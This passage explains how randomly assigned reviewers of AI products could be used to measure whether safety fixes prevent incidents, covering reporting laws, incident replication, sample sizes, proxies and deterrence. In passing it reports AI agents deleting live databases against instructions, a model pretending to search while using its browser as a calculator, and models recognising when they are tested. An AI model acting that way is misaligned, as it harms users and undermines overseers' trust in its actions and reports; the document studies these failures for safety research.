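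The definition of an incident could affect which reviewer looks better. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication, 72 caused real-world harm, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, and the rest came from developers' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations but only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents. If the directory included demonstrations, the security specialist from the earlier example would get credit for preventing attacks that might never have harmed a customer. If it included only incidents that caused real harm, a reviewer who worried about accidental deletions might do better.

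### Reports that the law requires

Developers know far more about their own failures than journalists do, and several governments now require them to report the worst ones. *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House, would impose a similar duty nationwide. All three concern frontier models, which the New York law and the federal bill define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

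| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Proposed |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss of control counts without an injury | No | No | Yes |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

The New York law's thresholds are very high, so an agent that wiped a small company's database would not count. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a *catastrophic risk*, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

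California's law has drawn complaints on this point. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that the details of one hack came from OpenAI and outside investigators the company had given limited access. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes proposals for wider incident reporting, but they are recommendations, not law.

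A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem of linking incidents to reviews. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires each report to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't specifically require the model's version or the name of whoever reviewed it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so an outside researcher couldn't match any incident to a reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would also keep individual reports confidential, but it would let the Commerce Department require further details by regulation, which could include the reviewer's name.

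These reporting duties also introduce detection bias. New York's 72-hour clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. So a reviewer who makes a developer monitor its model more closely increases the number of incidents the developer has to report. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the New York office is only required to review those from developers.

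The FRONTIER Act may never take effect. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) dates its introduction to 23 July. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027. If the Act passed, it would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties of their own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws among the Act's targets, so a study that relied on state reports could lose its data partway through.

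The EU AI Act's reporting rules are a closer fit for a product directory. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and requires a report even if only one person's health is seriously harmed. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident. The Act also requires many high-risk systems to be listed in a register, so researchers could identify products without incidents too. But the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Researchers shouldn't count on having several years of these reports soon.

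### Companies' enforcement logs

AI companies also log the accounts they ban, the requests they block and the agent actions their monitors flag. Outcomes in these logs are the easiest to link to a review, because the company knows which reviewer handled which account and when. The logs also include many minor events that no law covers.

What a company's logs contain depends on its own monitoring, which can change, as OpenAI's did when it released Astra. The logs also count blocked requests, which aren't harms. If a strict reviewer turns on a more sensitive filter, the log will show more blocked requests even if customers are safer. The researcher should count harms that got through and apply the same detector to every account, whatever the reviewer decided.

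Bans work like rejections, in that a banned account can't break the rules again. Comparing strict and lenient reviewers would therefore estimate how often the accounts that only the stricter reviewers would ban would have broken the rules again if left open. But the same person may open another account, and if the company fails to connect the two, the ban will look more effective than it was.

### Testing an incident report by rebuilding it

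Even a well-documented incident may have the wrong cause attached to it. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to test such claims. AI agents rebuild a reported incident offline in two versions that differ only in the hazard that the report blames. For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is

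τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard rather than just observing whether it was there. If τ_M is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version of the incident, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the ordinary tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

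This comparison isolates the hazard only if a reckless agent can cause the harm in the first version but not in the control, and everything else matches. Code checks these conditions before the experiment and determines afterwards whether harm occurred. The rebuild must also resemble the original incident, or the experiment will test a different failure. A model checks that ordinary work would lead an agent to the hazard, and this model comes from a different company than the builder.

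Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. Wang and colleagues say that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes later attempts. In the main runs, the five models reproduced it in 57 of the 108, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32 of those. Another 23 replications reproduced the harm only with older or weaker models, and 16 did so after the researchers changed the replication, for example by allowing the agent more turns. The controls received the same changes, but repeated attempts give harm more chances to appear.

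The control version often amounts to a fix that a reviewer could have required, such as a separate test database. Replication can therefore show whether that fix would have stopped a known failure, which is stronger evidence than the coders' judgements in Ng and colleagues' survey. Both methods rely on hindsight, though.

Researchers shouldn't drop incidents that fail to replicate. In ROGUE-AI, 12 replication attempts never reproduced the incident, mostly because the public reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. If strict reviewers make developers keep fuller records, incidents involving the products they review will be easier to replicate, so counting only replicated incidents would bring back detection bias.

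The replications could also serve as standard tests for a random sample of products. Running them on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Most ran in a simulated setup, but Wang and colleagues tried ten on two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each tool caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 for the same models in the simulation. The similar results are encouraging, although all ten replications involved destructive actions such as deleting files.

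Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. The choice of model would probably matter more in a group that included much weaker ones, but in these tests an incident record that listed only the model would omit most of what determined the harm. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the last tool output before the harmful action. The directory could require all four from every developer, regardless of which reviewer was assigned to the product.

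## How many reviews are needed when incidents are rare

Even with perfect incident records, the agent directory's 2,000 products are too few to show that fixes work. The gap between its two reviewers is ten incidents. If fixes did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

### From a standard error to a sample size

A yes-or-no outcome with an average rate of q has a standard deviation (SD) of √(q(1 − q)). The directory's average incident rate is 5.5%, so the SD is 0.228. If n products are split evenly between two reviewers, the standard error of the difference between their incident rates is 2 × 0.228 / √n, or about 1 percentage point for 2,000 products.

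Dividing by the 20-point gap in strictness multiplies this standard error by five, to about 5.1 points, which is as large as the estimate of −5. Each reviewer's strictness is 10 points from the average, so the SD of strictness is 0.1 and the whole calculation becomes

standard error ≈ SD of outcome / (√n × SD of strictness)

The formula also works with many reviewers. In the directory it gives a 95% interval from about −15 to +5 points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm.

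Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is real. The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to allow for bad luck. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (2.8 × SD of outcome / (effect × SD of strictness))²

The directory would need (2.8 × 0.228 / (0.05 × 0.1))², or about 16,300 products. With 2,000, the chance of a significant result is about one in six. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because an estimate has to reach about 10 points to be significant, which is twice the true effect.

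*Power calculator for instrumental variable analysis in pharmacoepidemiology* (Walker, Davies and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for studies that use doctors' prescribing habits as the instrument. It reduces to the formula used here when each reviewer gets half the cases. Across 27 sets of simulations, the predicted and simulated power differed by 0.4 percentage points on average. The outcomes were continuous, like blood pressure, so for incidents the formula is a planning guide that works best when many are expected.

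A study can have a high first-stage F statistic and still be too small. Comparing the directory's two reviewers would give an F of about 84, far above the conventional threshold of 10, but the study would still probably fail to detect an effect. In simulations from *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the standard error was as large as the true effect when that effect was small and F was held at about 100.

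The formula also needs the true SD of strictness, and small caseloads make the observed SD larger than the true one. With 20 products per reviewer, the SD of observed fix rates would be about 0.15 instead of 0.1. A researcher who used 0.15 would plan for 7,400 products, less than half the number required. For this reason, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn against judging a design by the observed spread and recommend looking at UJIVE's standard errors instead. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) also warns that simple formulas like this one treat the share of marginal cases as known, when the researcher has to estimate it from the same data.

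### When one product in a thousand has an incident

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 products would have a serious incident without a fix, and that a fix halves the risk. The effect is 0.05 percentage points and the SD of the outcome is about 0.032. If the SD of strictness is still 0.1, the directory needs about 3.1 million reviews. If a coin flip decided which products got a fix, it would need about 125,000. (Both figures use the incident rate without fixes. Allowing for the incidents that fixes prevent would lower them by about a quarter.)

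The factor of 25 comes from how little the reviewers differ. Assigning fixes by coin flip compares a group in which every product gets a fix with a group in which none does. The gap in the directory, 60% against 40%, is one-fifth as wide, and so is the resulting difference in incident rates. Detecting that smaller difference takes 5², or 25, times as many cases. *Sample size and power calculations in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, 2014) gives the general rule for studies that use genes as instruments, which is to divide the usual sample size by the squared correlation between the instrument and the treatment. In the directory that squared correlation is 0.04. The 80% of products that both reviewers would treat alike add noise but no information, which is why randomising only disputed cases is attractive.

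The table shows how many reviews are needed to detect a treatment that halves the incident rate.

| Incident rate without treatment | Coin flip | Reviewers at 30% and 70% | Reviewers at 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,100 | 7,100 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 12,400 | 78,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 125,000 | 780,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 125 million | 780 million | 3.1 billion |

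Reviewers may be more alike than any in the table. The Philadelphia bail magistrates' detention rates spanned only 3.7 points, so the standard deviation of those rates was at most 1.85 points. With reviewers that similar, the 1-in-1,000 case would take more than 90 million reviews.

Adjusting for known risk factors, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call *precision controls*, saves few reviews when incidents are rare, although it normally helps by removing some of the variation in outcomes. Suppose the files identify exactly which half of the products are ten times as risky as the rest. If the riskier products have incidents 20% of the time and the others 2%, adjusting for risk explains about 8% of the variation and saves about 8% of the reviews. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.02%, it saves less than 0.1%, because almost all the variation is due to chance.

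### Catastrophes and frontier releases

A leniency design can't directly measure whether strict review prevents one-in-a-million catastrophes, because no reviewer will ever see 3 billion comparable AI systems. Direct measurement would also require waiting for many of the catastrophes that review is meant to prevent.

There are too few frontier model releases to measure effects even on common outcomes. Suppose a researcher collected 50 releases that had been randomly assigned to reviewers, and studied an outcome that affects half of them, such as a serious jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) in the first month. With a strictness SD of 0.1, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.5 / (√50 × 0.1), or 198 percentage points, but the largest possible effect is 100. Even a study that tossed a coin for each release could reliably detect only effects of about 40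 points or more.

Testing a single model for rare failures runs into a similar limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what it means when a model gives no harmful answer to any of 520 test prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. To compare a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000, divide the probability of a clean sheet under the first by its probability under the second:

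(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one about a 44% chance. Shifting the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 to the same degree would take 46,049, since an event ten times rarer needs about ten times the data, as in the table. These counts assume that the prompts are independent. Kaur estimates that if each template supplied 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test would provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

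The test is more practical because running a prompt takes far less effort than conducting a review, but it measures only one model's failure rate on those prompts. It doesn't show whether a stricter reviewer would have lowered that rate.

### Counting something more common

A researcher would need fewer reviews to study a more common outcome. If 10% of products break the directory's rules within a year and a fix halves that share, about 28,000 reviews would be enough. The researcher would use rule violations as a *proxy*, also called a surrogate, for serious incidents.

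*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions under which such a substitution works. The treatment must be as good as randomly assigned. Once the proxy is known, the treatment must not help predict the final outcome. And the proxy must predict that outcome in the study just as it did in the older data used to estimate the relationship. In the directory, chance assigns the reviewer rather than the fix, so the second condition requires that two products with the same violations be equally likely to injure someone, whoever reviewed them.

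A proxy that correlates with the outcome can still give a wrong estimate of strict review's effect. Suppose past records show injuries from 1% of products with a violation and 0.1% of products without one. Strict review cuts the share of products with violations from 20% to 10%, so we would predict from the records that the share causing injuries will fall from 0.28% to 0.19%. But developers' carelessness might cause both violations and injuries. If strict review removes violations without making developers more careful, the share causing injuries stays at 0.28%. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden common cause can lead to overestimating the treatment's effect in this way, even when the whole effect passes through the proxy.

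The proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. For example, requiring an agent to ask before every payment would reduce unauthorised payments, but it could increase large losses if customers got used to clicking "yes".

Technology companies have a lot of experience with proxies because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. In one exception, Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Most of this evidence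 compares an outcome with the same outcome later, and it is harder to tell whether minor AI failures predict severe ones. The experts also warned that attempts to validate proxies often have too little data to detect a bad one.

#### Near misses

A near miss, such as a wrong payment that the bank stopped, seems close to the harm that matters. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Among public databases, the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents, while the OECD's monitor records hazards separately, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

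The directory could require its own near-miss reports, but detection bias would probably be worse than for injuries, since a near miss often leaves no victim to complain. A near miss can also mean that a safeguard worked, as can a blocked request in a company's logs.

#### Failures found by later probing

Instead of relying on reports, testers could run the same tests on every product after review, but the choice of tests matters a great deal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, counted misbehaviour, and compared the results with what happened after release. Among types of disallowed content whose real rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests using prompts chosen because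 they had made earlier models misbehave were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

An ordinary red-team score can be a misleading proxy for incidents, partly because models can tell when they are being tested. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If strict reviewers push developers to do well on tests, the developers' products could improve more on the proxy than in use.

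Testing with realistic conversations also has limits. The simulation predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Such an error matters less to a leniency design if it affects every reviewer's products equally, because the direction of the difference between reviewers would still be correct. But a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

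Newer methods search for rare failures more efficiently. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, tries variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method that needs 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to up to a thousand times more queries.

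These methods could help a leniency design by replacing a yes-or-no outcome with each product's estimated probability of failure. Suppose those probabilities average 1 in 1,000, with an SD of 2 in 1,000 across products, and testers can measure them exactly. The directory would then need about 12,500 reviews instead of 3.1 million, because the outcome no longer depends on which products happened to fail that year. The main weakness is that a probability measured in testing may not match the one in use. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment, and they studied overlong and repetitive answers rather than harm to people.

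Some harms can't be found by probing a model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's error was ordinary, and the harm came from sending police before anyone had checked the image. Across 1,331 reported incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues linked harm more often to deployment, governance and misuse than to defects in the model. The pattern is tentative because their coders agreed only moderately on the causes. Still, a directory based only on probes of the underlying model would miss any benefit from reviewers who fix how people use it.

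Researchers could eventually check a proxy against the real outcome for moderately rare harms, but not for catastrophes, because they would need the very data that the proxy is meant to replace. A study showing that strict review reduces minor failures would support a claim about catastrophes only if there were separate reasons to think the two have the same causes.

### Pooling data and weighting by severity

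Several companies could combine their reviews, with each reviewer compared only with colleagues at the same company. Each company would contribute information in proportion to its number of cases times the squared SD of its reviewers' strictness. A company with 20,000 cases and an SD of 0.02 would add less than half as much information as one with 2,000 cases and an SD of 0.1. Recruiting companies whose reviewers differ widely in strictness is therefore more useful than recruiting large ones. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as an incident and as a required fix. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing definitions are too inconsistent to make incident data comparable.

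Combining minor and severe incidents in one score that gives severe ones more weight brings back the rarity problem. Suppose 5% of products have a minor incident, worth 1 point, and 1 in 1,000 has a severe one, worth 100. If fixes halve both rates, detecting the effect takes about 60,000 reviews using minor incidents alone but about 1.4 million using the combined score, because a few severe incidents cause nearly all the variation in the score. Lowering the weight of severe incidents to 10 reduces the number of reviews to about 130,000, but the score then mostly reflects minor incidents.

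### Reporting what the data rule out

A small study can still be useful if researchers report which effects it rules out. Suppose the directory reviews 100,000 products, serious incidents happen at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the estimated effect of a fix is zero, with a 95% interval from about 2 fewer incidents per 1,000 marginal products to 2 more. Preventing every incident would mean only 1 fewer per 1,000, so the study can't rule out that fixes work perfectly, but it does rule out that they add more than about 2 incidents per 1,000 marginal products. Readers couldn't learn either result from "no significant effect" alone.

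If nobody records any incidents, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. Kaur recommends reporting an upper limit instead, which for 520 prompts with no incidents is a harm rate of 0.57%. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. If each of the directory's two reviewers had 1,000 products and no incidents, either one's true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Dividing that 0.3% by the 20-point gap in strictness shows that a fix could still raise or lower the risk for marginal products by about 1.5 percentage points.

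## From the effect of a stricter reviewer to the effect of a stricter policy

Suppose the agent directory has collected enough reviews to trust its original result that, within a year, 5% of the strict reviewer's products have an incident, compared with 6% of the lenient reviewer's. The directory's managers now want all reviews to be strict. Whether this lowers the overall incident rate from 5.5% to 5%, as one would expect, depends partly on how they make the change.

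One way to make the policy stricter is to send every product to the strict reviewer. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, point out that the effect of this change can be estimated from the existing data, because the strict reviewer has already handled a random sample of the products. The estimate does not require monotonicity, but it does assume that the strict reviewer would work as carefully on 2,000 products as on 1,000.

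It is harder to predict what happens if the managers tell the lenient reviewer to require fixes for 60% of products. The 5% prediction assumes that this reviewer would add the 200 products that only the strict reviewer fixes now. This relies on what economists call *policy invariance*, the assumption that reviewers share one ranking of products and the policy changes only their cut-offs. But the lenient reviewer could also meet the quota by picking 200 of the 400 products that neither reviewer fixes now. Those 400 had only 8 incidents in total, so these fixes would probably prevent about 4 at most, instead of 10.

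Monotonicity doesn't solve this, because it describes how reviewers rank products today, not how they would fill a quota. Kolesár and colleagues instead propose assuming a limit on how often reviewers could plausibly disagree, using data from panels like the ones Sigstad studied. They tried this on Massachusetts prosecutors who decide whether to drop minor charges. Sending all cases to the most lenient tenth of prosecutors would reduce later criminal complaints. To conclude the same about a quota for the other prosecutors, Kolesár and colleagues had to assume either an unreasonably high level of agreement among prosecutors or limited differences in how defendants respond.

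### Preparing for an unknown reviewer

Developers can also respond to a policy before review begins. Suppose that 8% of the directory's products would have an incident if nobody reviewed them. The directory announces that it will review every product and that a computer will pick the reviewer. Since developers don't know which reviewer they will get, they all test more and add safeguards before submitting. This response to the prospect of review, a form of *deterrence*, lowers the incident rate from 8% to 6% for both reviewers' products. The reviewers' fixes then lower it to 5% for the lenient reviewer's products and 4% for the strict reviewer's.

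The incident rates for the two reviewers' products differ by 1 percentage point, but introducing strict review has lowered the overall incident rate by 4 points. Half of that reduction comes from deterrence, which lowers both reviewers' rates equally and so cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Deterrence would also cancel out if the directory tightened an existing regime, because developers who expected tougher reviews would prepare more under either reviewer.

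Because of deterrence, a leniency design normally understates the benefit of a stricter policy. But developers might respond to the policy by polishing whatever reviewers check and neglecting everything else, or by doing less of their own testing because they expect a strict reviewer to catch their mistakes. If developers do prepare better, reviewers will have fewer flaws to find, so each required fix might prevent fewer incidents.

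Deterrence can be much larger than the direct effect of enforcement. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied audits by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare hired private firms to check hospitals' claims and take back payments for unnecessary stays. Each firm covered its own region, and some were much more aggressive than others. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals that had different auditors, before and after the programme expanded in 2011. When auditors checked an extra 1% of admissions, hospitals admitted 2% fewer patients. Of the savings from additional audits, 89% came from admissions that hospitals stopped making and 11% from payments that the auditors reclaimed.

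A leniency design would probably have missed most of that 89%. Shi could detect deterrence because hospitals knew which firm would audit them. If Medicare had randomly assigned a firm to each claim after the patient went home, every hospital would have prepared for the same mix of firms, and comparing the firms would have shown mainly how much money each one reclaimed. The study shows that a comparison between reviewers could miss much of a policy's effect, though the split might be very different for AI developers, and these savings are money rather than prevented injuries.

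### Fixes that spread and users who leave

A decision about one product can also affect incidents involving another. Suppose the strict reviewer makes some shopping agents confirm each payment, and competitors copy the fix in half of the lenient reviewer's 200 marginal products, preventing 5 of the 10 extra incidents. The difference between the reviewers halves, and the estimated effect of a fix shrinks from −5 points to −2.5, even though the strict reviewer's decisions have prevented more incidents than they would have without the copying.

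Such spillovers can be large when people hear about a violation. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the US workplace safety regulator, which issued a press release whenever a company's penalties passed a cut-off. The American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports that after a release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Other research found that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Companies improved only where unions were strong, probably because the publicity helped workers make demands. Publicity about unsafe AI products might therefore achieve little unless customers or staff can put pressure on developers.

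The problem is more extreme when agents share an underlying model. If the strict reviewer finds a flaw in the model and its developer corrects it, every agent built on that model becomes safer, including those that went to the lenient reviewer. If all fixes worked this way, the two reviewers' agents would have the same incident rate, and fixes would appear useless. The directory could avoid this by sending all agents built on one model to the same reviewer. But each model would then count as a single random draw, and there are far fewer models than agents.

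Copied fixes and shared models make strict review look less effective than it is. Displacement, in which customers who can't get a rejected product switch to something else, usually makes it look more effective. If customers leave the directory, a study that counts only incidents on the directory misses any incidents they have elsewhere. If they switch to products that the lenient reviewer listed, the extra use may add incidents to that reviewer's total, which makes the strict reviewer look better by comparison.

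Displacement may also get worse when a policy applies to everyone. While one reviewer is still lenient, a customer who loses a rejected product can easily find another on the directory. Suppose the rejected product would have had an 8% incident rate and the substitute has a 2% rate, so the rejection lowers the customer's risk by 6 percentage points. Once every reviewer is strict, customers have fewer approved products to choose from, and some may turn to unreviewed agents, including those built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If unreviewed agents have a 12% incident rate, customers who switch to them face a risk 4 points higher than with the rejected product. The policy would increase harm overall if more than 60% of displaced customers switched to unreviewed agents. Even a study that followed every displaced customer before the policy took effect couldn't measure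 that percentage.

### How the effect changes with strictness

Even without deterrence or spillovers, the effect of a fix may depend on how strict reviewers already are. The directory's estimate of −5 points is an average over all its marginal products. *Marginal treatment effects* break this average down by level of reviewer strictness.

Suppose all reviewers rank products in the same order, from most to least worrying. Give each product a position U between 0 and 1, so that a product at 0.45 gets a fix from any reviewer who requires fixes for at least 45% of products. The marginal treatment effect at position u is

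MTE(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u]

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without a fix, and E means the average. The *marginal treatment effect curve* shows this average at every position.

A researcher can estimate the curve by ordering reviewers by strictness and calculating the usual ratio for each pair of neighbours. Chyn and colleagues explain that this ratio becomes the slope of the outcome against strictness as the gap between neighbours shrinks. The example below has four reviewers with equal caseloads.

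| Reviewer's fix rate | Incident rate | Effect of a fix, compared with the reviewer above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0% | |
| 40% | 6.0% | −10 points |
| 50% | 5.4% | −6 points |
| 60% | 5.2% | −2 points |

The general formula gives a single estimate of −6 points for these reviewers, which hides that each increase in strictness achieves less than the one before. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that a flat curve would suggest that fixes have similar effects on products outside the observed range. They add that nobody appears to have worked out the formal properties of this method when there are many reviewers.

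The curve requires full monotonicity, because it is calculated by treating each small difference in incident rates between reviewers of similar strictness as the effect of requiring fixes for a small group of products. Suppose one reviewer requires fixes for 52% of products and another for 50%, but they disagree about 18%. The first alone would require fixes for 10%, and the second alone for 8%. The difference between their incident rates reflects all of those disagreements, but the calculation attributes it to just 2% of products. Average monotonicity can be enough for the overall estimate, but not for the individual points on the curve.

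Estimating the curve also takes a lot of data. If each reviewer in the table had 1,000 products, the standard error of each effect would be about 10 points, so the apparent decline from −10 to −2 could easily be due to chance. Researchers therefore usually fit a smooth curve to the data from all the reviewers, and the result depends partly on the shape they choose.

### Beyond the strictest reviewer

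The observed fix rates in the table range from 30% to 60%, so predicting the effect of a rate outside that range requires extrapolation. Suppose the directory wants to require fixes for 70% of products. If the average effect of −6 points applied to the additional products, the incident rate would fall from 5.2% to 4.6%. If the last effect of −2 points continued, it would fall only to 5.0%. If the effect kept changing by 4 points at each step, the next effect would be +2 points, and the incident rate would rise to 5.4%. We can't tell from the four reviewers' data which prediction is right.

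The data put an upper limit on how much the policy could help. Suppose the strictest reviewer leaves 400 of 1,000 products unfixed, and these have 8 incidents. Requiring more fixes can prevent at most those 8, so the incident rate can't fall below 4.4% unless developers also change their behaviour in other ways. There is no similar limit on how much harm the extra fixes might do.

*Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (Ren, 2025) shows that conventional confidence intervals for extrapolated effects are typically too short when reviewers' rates don't vary enough to estimate the curve's shape. This can occur even when the F statistic is high. If half the reviewers have rates near 40% and the rest near 60%, F can be very high, but two clusters of points can't show how the curve bends between or beyond them. In one of Ren's simulations, a standard test rejected the true effect 14% of the time instead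 of the intended 5%.

A real policy change sometimes provides a check. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, studied the prosecutors' office in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, one of the sources for Kolesár and colleagues' analysis. Prosecutors took turns handling first hearings, and some dropped more nonviolent minor cases than others. Among marginal defendants, dropping the case lowered the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points. The estimated marginal treatment effects did not suggest that dropping more cases would backfire, but they covered only the range of leniency in the data.

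In January 2019 a new district attorney, Rachael Rollins, took office after promising not to prosecute most such cases. The share of cases that prosecutors dropped rose by about 6 points from 36%, and the share of defendants with a new complaint within a year fell by about 3 points. This supports the earlier finding that dropping cases reduces later complaints. Dividing the second change by the first, before rounding, implies that dropping a case lowers the chance of a new complaint by 59 points, which seems too large. Only 30% of prosecuted defendants had a new complaint within a year, so the defendants whose cases were dropped because of the change would have had to be about twice as likely as that to get one if prosecuted. The new leadership may also have affected complaints in other ways.

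Dropping more cases could have encouraged people who had never been arrested to commit crimes, and neither comparison of defendants would show this. Agan and colleagues therefore looked at crimes reported to the Boston police. Reports of property damage and theft fell, and reports did not increase in any category they examined. An AI directory could likewise track incidents across the whole market after a policy change, including those involving products never submitted to it.

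### Weighing the costs

An estimate of prevented incidents isn't enough to choose a level of strictness, because fixes also cost money, delay useful products and take up reviewers' time. Suppose these costs add up to $4,000 per fix. In the table, raising the fix rate from 30% to 40% prevents one incident for every 10 extra fixes, at a cost of $40,000. Each prevented incident costs about $67,000 when going from 40% to 50%, and $200,000 when going from 50% to 60%. If preventing an incident is worth $100,000 to the directory, it should stop at 50%. Someone who used the average effect of −6 points for every step would go on to 60%, because they would put the cost of that step at about $67,000 per prevented incident too.

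Random assignment can also help measure some of these downsides. The researcher replaces incidents in the formula with months of delay, lost sales or hours of review. For example, if the strict reviewer's products launch 0.6 months later on average and that reviewer's fix rate is 20 percentage points higher, each extra fix delays launch by 3 months on average, provided the reviewers don't affect launch dates in other ways. Lost benefits are harder to measure. If the directory delays an agent that catches medication errors, patients may suffer harm that never appears in the directory's incident records.

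Comparing reviewers doesn't reveal the costs of preparing for review, or the benefits of deterrence, because both are the same whichever reviewer is assigned. Shi measured these costs separately, using hospitals' accounts. For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration. Most of this was a one-time increase when the programme expanded, and part of it paid for software that checks whether a patient needs to be admitted.

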